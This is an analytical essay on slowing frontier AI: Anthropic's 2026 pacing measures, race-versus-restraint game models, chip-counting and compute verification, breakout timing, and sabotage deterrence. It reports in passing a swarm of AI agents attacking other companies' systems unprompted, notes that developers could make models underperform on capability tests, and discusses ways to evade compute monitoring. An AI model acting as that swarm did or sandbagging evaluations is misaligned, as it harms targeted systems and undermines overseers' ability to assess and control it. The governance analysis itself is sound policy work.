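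*Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that governments still support the treaty strongly in words but do too little to carry it out. At the review conference, governments had a chance to improve the terms for countries that forgo nuclear weapons. An early draft contained stronger language on legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against these countries, but the final version removed or weakened it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball add that the five recognised nuclear powers, which disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals.

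## Would slowing AI alone carry the same cost?

Ukraine also comes up in arguments about AI. In an online debate about banning the most dangerous AI research, one participant compared people who want to slow AI to Cold War campaigners against nuclear missiles. The participant wrote that the campaigners were right about the danger, but their country was in a race and could expect its rivals to secretly break any agreement. The participant added that Israel, Taiwan and South Africa had all worked on the bomb in secret, and that Ukraine was now suffering for choosing to cooperate.

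The argument against slowing down alone is that the most capable AI may give whoever has it a decisive military and economic advantage, and that some rival will keep building it whatever anyone else does. A country that slows down alone will therefore end up at the mercy of a stronger one, and promises made beforehand will not protect it.

Ukraine's disarmament is good evidence for the claim about promises, but it doesn't help us judge whether rivals would keep building AI. Russia and Ukraine were not in a race, and Ukraine's "choice to cooperate" was not part of a deal to disarm together.

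### The same reasoning inside the industry

People in the AI industry reason similarly without mentioning Ukraine. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) states the usual diagnosis in its headline. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark gave a fuller version that June in *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

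Favaro and Clark were writing about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's new code. They think slowing down would probably be good if it worked, but fear that it might only let the least cautious developers catch up. They write that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion they want. They expect that Anthropic would practise reciprocal restraint, slowing down or pausing if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

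In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the effort to be international (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but it is easier for a company to endorse tools that everyone might use one day than to slow down first.

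Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' computer systems that summer without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

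Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

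In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he wanted laws to slow development, and he announced that Anthropic had begun to act without waiting for them.

### What Anthropic did alone

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had taken these steps:

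- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei's assurance that no particular incident had prompted the delay.
- It moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend.
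- It promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It began working with outside evaluators inside the company.

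The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time some of these measures would gain. The table gives the median estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and includes a longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start pretraining six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
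| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep to them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment. All the estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first one is slightly too low. Even so, a six-week delay can plausibly gain only a few days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it. When pretraining starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November.

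Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei is thinking of Anthropic's lead, while Lifland is estimating the time gained for safety. Yet if the delay holds back Anthropic's technology by only a few days, Anthropic probably loses little of its technical lead, although a late product can still lose customers. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what would be lost in a real halt.

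Some people doubt that it was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. American officials had a similar doubt about Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985. The evaluators inside Anthropic might settle the question, if they are free to publish what they find.

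Anthropic wants other companies to follow, much as Osgood wanted a superpower's first small step to draw a response. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself. It argues that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as a model are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

### The critics

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and winners of the top prizes in mathematics and computer science. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81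 billion, the most any company has raised this way. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

The signatories do not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The heads of two groups that campaign for a pause signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They all object to the gap between the company's warnings and its conduct. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma might sincerely warn about the race while taking part in it, so the gap does not prove bad faith.

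A more specific charge is harder to dismiss. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's complaint that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is a version of the commitment problem, because a company that makes a promise only to itself can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic could do the same with the steps it took in November.

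Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and its competitors copy them to keep up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by staying at the front Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build more powerful AI sooner. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that good practices can also spread from a company in second place, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could give up first place and keep some of its influence.

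Lifland and his colleagues recommend that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. This unilateral restraint would be reversible, unlike Ukraine's disarmament once its warheads were in Russia.

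Some campaigners want every company to stop now, whatever the others do. Their case is strongest if advanced AI is almost certain to kill everyone, because then it does not matter who builds it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, so he and these campaigners disagree mainly about how large the risk is.

At lower levels of risk, it matters who builds AI first. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that expects an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it wins and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. By its own estimate, that company would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every company can believe it is the safer one. If two companies both believe this, both will race, even though at least one of them is wrong.

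### What a nuclear comparison can do

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. She found broad agreement that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI, unlike a warhead, is useful throughout the economy. The works also point out that software is hard to monitor, that private companies rather than governments lead its development, and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger.

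Hatz still defends the comparison, because most of its uses do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry. It provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as a way to preserve American dominance. The plan also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took it seriously.

The Ukrainian case can likewise show how a commitment problem works and why it is risky to trade something irreplaceable for a vague promise. But Hatz also passes on cautions about reasoning from history. Nobody can rerun history with one decision changed, the surviving records may be biased, and a single case cannot establish a rule. The prediction that a country which slows AI will meet Ukraine's fate rests on one case, so it is worth checking how similar the two situations are.

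### What a developer that slows down still has

If Anthropic fell behind, it would lose customers, income and probably some of its best staff, and it might go bankrupt, but it would not come under military attack. The United States would be hardly less safe from China, because OpenAI and Google would still be developing AI there. For the same reason, though, a halt by Anthropic alone would do little to slow AI down.

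The comparison with Ukraine is closer if a whole country slows down. If the United States did so and China did not, China might gain military advantages that no promise could offset. But the United States would keep its nuclear weapons, its army and its alliances. It would be in Ukraine's position only if China could use AI to take away its ability to retaliate, for example by finding American submarines or stopping American missiles. That may become possible, but it assumes much more than that AI will be very useful.

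A country that had fallen behind might also threaten to sabotage its rival's data centres. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues, who argue that such threats could deter a country from trying to dominate the world with AI. This could give the weaker side protection that Ukraine lacked, but it could also create new ways for a war to start.

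A developer that pauses also keeps what it has already built. Anthropic still has its models, computers and researchers, and could resume pretraining tomorrow. In this respect its delay is much more like Gorbachev's testing halt than Ukraine's disarmament.

However, a pause gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts. Favaro and Clark report that the length of the tasks AI models can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. If one developer stopped improving its models and a rival kept up that pace, the rival's models could handle tasks about 27 per cent longer after six weeks and eight times as long after a year. If the better models also speed up research, the gap will widen faster, and the developer that paused might never catch up, even though it could restart at any time.

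A lead can give a country room to slow down without falling behind. Ukraine had no such room because it was far weaker than Russia from its first day of independence. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so American companies could slow down somewhat together and still be ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead allows for reasonable precautions.

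But Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than his estimate of the American lead, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. On either view, the United States could use its lead for part of that time, but it would need China to slow down as well for the rest. Amodei includes co-operation with China in his plan, though Lifland complains that he says little about it in the second essay.

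Using up a lead could also make the race more dangerous. In a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz summarises, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A leader that slows down until its rivals catch up might therefore gain a few months of careful work and then face a more reckless race. It would do better to give up only part of its lead, unless it had good reason to expect the others to slow down too.

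### When the builder is in danger too

A developer may also want to slow down for its own protection. Ukraine's warheads could not have acted on their own, but Amodei and his critics both worry that people could lose control of advanced AI. Losing control would harm the developer as well as everyone else, so this danger can change the developer's incentive to race.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each values leading at 10, a tie at 6, trailing at 2 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent if both race and 10 per cent if neither does. The table shows the average value to one developer of each combination of choices, for two estimates of the risk when only one races.

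| Outcome for the developer | Lone racer creates a 40% risk | Lone racer creates a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the other holds back | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Both hold back | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Both race | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

At a 40 per cent risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the other developer does, so both race and each gets 3 instead of the 5.4 from both holding back. At 50 per cent it is a stag hunt, because a developer does better if both hold back (5.4) than if it races alone (5). The change comes at 46 per cent, where racing alone is also worth 5.4. The payoff for trailing does not affect this threshold, so above it even a developer that greatly fears falling behind prefers mutual restraint to racing alone.

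Holding back alone is still risky in a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the other developer holds back, the expected value of restraint is 5.4p + (1 − p) and that of racing is 5p + 3(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice only if p is above about 83 per cent. So a developer that is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back will still race, even though both would prefer to stop together.

In both columns, a developer whose rival races gets 3 by racing too and at most 1.2 by holding back. If a lone racer creates a 40 per cent risk, holding back alone would be the better choice if two racers together created a risk above 80 per cent, because racing would then be worth less than 1.2. It would also be better if trailing were worth more than 5 instead of 2, which may be realistic for a company whose rivals are reasonably careful and whose government protects it.

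The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe is. In the table, it is worth 0, only a little less than trailing, but most people would consider losing human control much worse than coming second. If a catastrophe counts as −10, holding back together is better than racing alone whenever a lone racer creates a risk above 28 per cent. Holding back against a rival that keeps racing is better than racing too if it cuts the risk from 50 per cent to less than a third. Between 28 and 33 per cent, a developer should therefore hold back whatever its rival does. At 30 per cent, for example, holding back is worth −1.6 and racing −2 if the rival races, while holding back is worth 4.4 and racing 4 if the rival holds back. Above a third, the game is a stag hunt again.

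If there were only two developers, one might be able to reduce the danger that much by stopping, but one of five or six probably could not. This supports Favaro and Clark's view that a lone pause accomplishes little. A country that stopped all its developers at once would have a better chance.

A leader could also slow down without giving up first place. Suppose its rival is also racing, and catastrophe is again valued at 0. Going at full speed is worth 5, because leading is worth 10 and the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. If slowing down cut the risk to 40 per cent, it would be worth 6 if the leader stayed ahead and 1.2 if the rival overtook it. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead was below about 21 per cent. If it cut the risk by only one percentage point, that threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. A pause should therefore be long enough to make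 a real difference to safety but shorter than the lead, which may be impossible.

All of this assumes the developers agree about the risk. If one puts the danger from a lone racer at 40 per cent and the other at 50, the more optimistic one will race whatever its rival does. The more pessimistic one would have been willing to stop if both did, but if it knows what its rival believes, it will race too.

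## What would an agreement to slow AI need?

Two developers may each be willing to slow down if the other does, but neither can rely on the other's word. The Budapest Memorandum shows several mistakes that such a deal should avoid. Its duties were vague, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. Russia faced no agreed penalty for breaking it, and Ukraine, which could not have rebuilt a deterrent in time, bore almost all the risk. Proposals for AI, most of which would have the United States and China as the main parties, address some of these problems much better than others.

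### Deciding what to limit

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a fairly concrete proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They would pause frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited facilities.

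This is much more precise than anything Ukraine received. But 2029 may be late, since Lifland and his colleagues at the same project now want a pause much sooner.

Inspectors can count missile silos, but they have no simple way to tell whether an AI system has reached the level of top human experts. A limit on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would be easier to check. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though exceeding that threshold brings extra duties, not a ban.

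*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways around such a threshold. A developer can train a model just below the threshold and then fine-tune or enlarge it, train it to imitate a bigger model, or give it more computing time for each answer. Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less effective. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained at the threshold could match one that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start.

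Tests of what a model can do measure something closer to what governments care about, but they are a less reliable basis for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought the science of such tests was too immature to verify many important properties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that even proof that a model scored below a set limit would not show that the limit makes anyone safer. If a high score meant a developer had to stop, the developer would also have a reason to make its model underperform.

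Negotiators may have to accept a crude measure and keep revising it. START I's counting rules for warheads were crude too, but missiles changed slowly, and the treaty's limits lasted 15 years. Limits on AI might need revising every few months, and each revision would give both sides a chance to renegotiate the deal.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

Frontier AI takes a lot of hardware, which is a big advantage for inspectors. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They divide verification into checking that declared chips did what their owner claims and checking that there are no undeclared chips.

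Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because a hidden site may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run across many small sites. Factories are a good place to start counting because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari.

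Inspectors would have to count AI chips very accurately. If a country has a million chips and inspectors lose track of 1 per cent, the missing 10,000 would be enough for a large project. Losing track of 1 per cent of a superpower's nuclear warheads would matter much less, because its rival would still have thousands.

Chips could also report their own location. A network of servers would send each chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device reply in its place.

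Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. Power meters can show that a site is busy, and infrared images from above can reveal the heat from an undeclared site, but Ansari warns that training an AI model can look much like simulating the climate. Software that sorts computing jobs by their electronic traces has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it.

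A more promising method is to make the operator account for all its computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove how it used 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 equal the output of fewer than 300 chips running all month, too few for a frontier project.

Inspectors could test the records by re-running a random sample of the work and seeing whether they get the same result. If 2 per cent of the records were false, checking 100 of them would have an 87 per cent chance of exposing at least one. But inspectors have to re-run the work in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

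Whistleblowers, interviews and spies could reveal any kind of violation, and none of them needs new technology. They work better when more people know the secret. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. A project of 200 people then has a 63 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and a project of 20 people only about 10 per cent. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so these methods may get weaker as they become more important. They can also be slow. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, yet no senior scientist exposed it until 1989.

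| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Declared chips leaving a site | Chips that nobody declared | Yes, if inspectors get in |
| Chips that report their location | Smuggled or relocated chips | Chips with a stolen key | Soon in software, later with strong protection against tampering |
| Power and heat monitoring | Large data centres | The purpose of the computing | Yes, for rough estimates |
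| Re-running samples of work | False records | Work on undeclared chips | No, it needs a jointly trusted data centre |
| Meters in chips, taps on the cables between them | Training disguised as other work | Work on undeclared chips | No |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Any violation | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but reliability is unknown |

The methods that would reveal the most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use. If work began in January 2027, they would be widely used between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That would be just in time for Plan A's pause in 2035, but too late for an agreement next year. Devices that attach to existing chips could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

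Researchers also disagree about a simpler idea, letting small groups of chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. A group of 128 chips could then answer users' questions but could not easily join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising and think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is more doubtful, because companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, so the idea might still work for some years.

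Nuclear inspectors had to check compliance without learning too much about the weapons, and the same problem is probably worse for AI. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, has the model itself, whereas an inspector who learned a missile's design still did not have a missile. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that analyse the data on site and release only the conclusion. They outline a plausible solution to every technical problem they identify, but expect that a determined state could get around the devices until engineers make substantial progress.

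### How much time would a victim of cheating have?

Even perfect detection of a violation is useless if it comes too late for a response. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled how much time a country would have to respond if another country broke out of a mutual pause, and whether that would be enough to sustain the agreement.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader halted and the follower kept going, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its original lag. This is because the follower gets most of its progress by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version with steady research speeds,

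catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If copying supplies 80 per cent of its progress, u is 4 and the formula gives about 2.

If both countries now pause but keep installing chips, the follower can catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause is as far behind as it was at the start, but its research runs twice as fast, so it needs only 8.6 months to catch up. After two years it needs 5.7 months. Gan treats this catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme, as the response window. The window starts when the follower begins cheating, so detection and reaction must both happen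 within it.

Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of detection within that window. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out without a timely response, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the victim detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries end up racing. Cheating is then no better than compliance if the chance of timely detection is at least

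(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 32 per cent.

A 32 per cent chance of catching cheating within 12 months takes fairly light monitoring. The same chance within six months takes about twice as much, and each country will accept monitoring only if it costs no more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window for catching cheating falls to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would still prefer a pause to a race, but the monitoring needed to make the pause safe from cheating would cost each of them more than it gains from pausing.

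| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

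Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself less dangerous. Gan assumes it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up, not when the agreement breaks down.

These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of the future. Other inputs give very different dates. The example assumes that a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the game instead uses the much higher risks from Gan's simulation of AI development, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a milder version of that simulation, it lasts until month 0.1, or about three days.

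The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. But in the simulation, even if the leader stayed paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated, the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. A breakout would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a cyberattack.

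A 32 per cent chance of detection is also not very reassuring, since 68 per cent of attempted breakouts would succeed. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require more than three times as much monitoring as the two countries are willing to buy in the example.

The model's mechanism is more convincing than its dates. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a cheater can move faster the longer it waits, even though nothing visible has changed. Limiting chips as well is one remedy, because the response window in the model would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. But chips have many other uses, so freezing them would cost far more than pausing frontier training. Plan A's five-year pause would probably need either a chip freeze or much cheaper monitoring.

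### Making a breach costly

The penalty in Gan's model is that the victim starts racing again. This threat is more believable than anything that backed the Budapest Memorandum, because the victim does better by carrying it out. It gets 1 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. In the earlier game about Ukraine, the West did better by abstaining.

The threat to restart the race won't deter cheating if racing is dangerous enough, because a country that expects a race to kill everyone might prefer to let a cheater win and hope for the best. This is why the agreement in the high-risk version cannot begin until month 6.1. Before then, neither side has done enough safety research to make a race survivable, so neither would restart it.

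Chips could also be designed to penalise violations. They might need a digital licence that expires unless several governments renew it, so if a country expelled the inspectors, its data centres would slow down. According to Ansari, the technology still needs research, and the political objections are harder to overcome. A major power is unlikely to accept a system that lets a rival help shut down its computers.

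Governments could also threaten sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think they will do so with or without a treaty, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival heading for dominance, or losing control of its AI, would first spy on the project and then covertly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first by hacking and finally with missiles. Since every state can expect this, none should dare to bid for dominance.

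They argue that defence against such attacks is impractical. A large data centre would take three to five times as long to build underground as an ordinary one, and the rival could sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, they want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each stage and to put data centres far from cities.

This would at least provide the penalty that Budapest lacked, but there are serious objections to relying on it:

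- Nobody has defined the point at which a project becomes intolerable. AI improves a little every week, and each step may look too small to justify an attack.
- The attacker has to know what the rival is doing. If it can't tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, it may strike too late or hit the wrong target.
- Training runs sometimes fail by themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors see this as useful cover for sabotage, but it also means that a government could mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate.
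- The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Fear of escalation made Ukraine's supporters hesitate to send tanks and missiles, and bombing a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would be far riskier.

The closest precedent is also discouraging. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran rebuilt them and enriched more uranium than before. The United States and Israel eventually bombed the nuclear sites of Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

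The threat of sabotage may work better as a reason to sign an agreement than as a replacement for one, because a government that accepts inspectors gives its rival less reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that a state could use the threat to demand inspections, and that AI systems could one day carry them out without revealing secrets.

### Sharing the risk

A mutual pause would be fairer than Ukraine's bargain in one important way, because either side could resume if the other cheated. But each side would need to keep the equipment to do so, and a dishonest country could use it to break the agreement.

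A pause would also keep the competitors in the same order. If American models are ahead when it starts, they stay ahead until it ends, and China may see this much as it sees a freeze on nuclear warheads. In Gan's basic example, the two countries expect equal shares of control after a race. If the leader expects 55 per cent instead, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 per cent, it falls to 2.9.

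American controls on chip exports to China can therefore both help and hinder an agreement. By slowing the follower down, they give the leader longer to notice cheating. A 25 per cent cut in the follower's own research speed adds about a month and a half to its catch-up time. But if the controls also make China expect to lose a race, they make it less interested in a deal that preserves the gap. China might want easier access to chips in return for inspections of how it uses them. Baker and colleagues suggest this exchange would also earn American companies more money.

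Other countries would have to take part too. The most advanced chips come mainly from companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and the machines that make them come mainly from the Netherlands. These countries would lose sales, and every country would share the danger if the agreement failed. A fair agreement would compensate those who lose most for some of their losses, as the NPT's members could have done for Ukraine.

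### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No government has come close to negotiating a pause, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

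On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI down. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

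Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed on basic safety limits. That report needs confirmation, because on the same day Trump told other leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is not clear whether the dialogue itself held the meeting due in November.

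Like the memorandum's consultation clause, the incident channel commits the two governments only to talk. It could still be worth having. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not limit weapons either, but a test ban soon followed. Relations over AI are less friendly than the summits suggest, though. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubt the goodwill will last.

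### The case against any agreement

Many people think an agreement to slow AI is impossible, undesirable or both. Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They add that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of secretly developing AI and would keep developing it too.

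Generals wanted the missiles that the INF Treaty destroyed, so the fact that armed forces want AI does not rule out an agreement. The point about verification is stronger, but governments could do something about that problem. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they had the political will to let inspectors look closely. The main uncertainty is whether they ever will. Britain would not let inspectors into its depots between the wars, and it had much less to hide there than a modern AI company has in its data centres.

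Some objections to an agreement would remain even if verification worked perfectly. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Someone who expects their own country to win the race and use AI well has little reason to stop it.

A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. If advanced AI could save a million lives a year through better medicine, a five-year pause would mean five million deaths that it could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the pause would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Supporters of a pause think the reduction would be far larger, while some opponents think it would be zero, or that a pause would increase the risk by giving the lead to whoever cheats.

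Gan's simulation gives some support to both. In it, two countries racing at full speed face an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause of 24 months cuts that to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can then protect everyone from the other's AI, but only to 79 per cent if it can't. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on what happens after it ends, which most proposals describe only briefly.

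Enforcement also poses a danger, because a system that monitors every large data centre and can switch off chips would give a great deal of power to whoever runs it. To reduce this danger, Baker and colleagues recommend exempting smaller computers and requiring several parties to approve any penalty. Those safeguards would help, but the pressure to extend the monitoring would grow as better methods allowed developers to train dangerous models on fewer chips.

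The United States might not need a treaty, at least for a while, if it keeps its lead. Scher and Thiergart note that with strict export controls and very good protection against theft, it could slow frontier AI through its own laws without fearing that someone else would build it first. But by Amodei's estimates, the lead is shorter than the extra time he wants.
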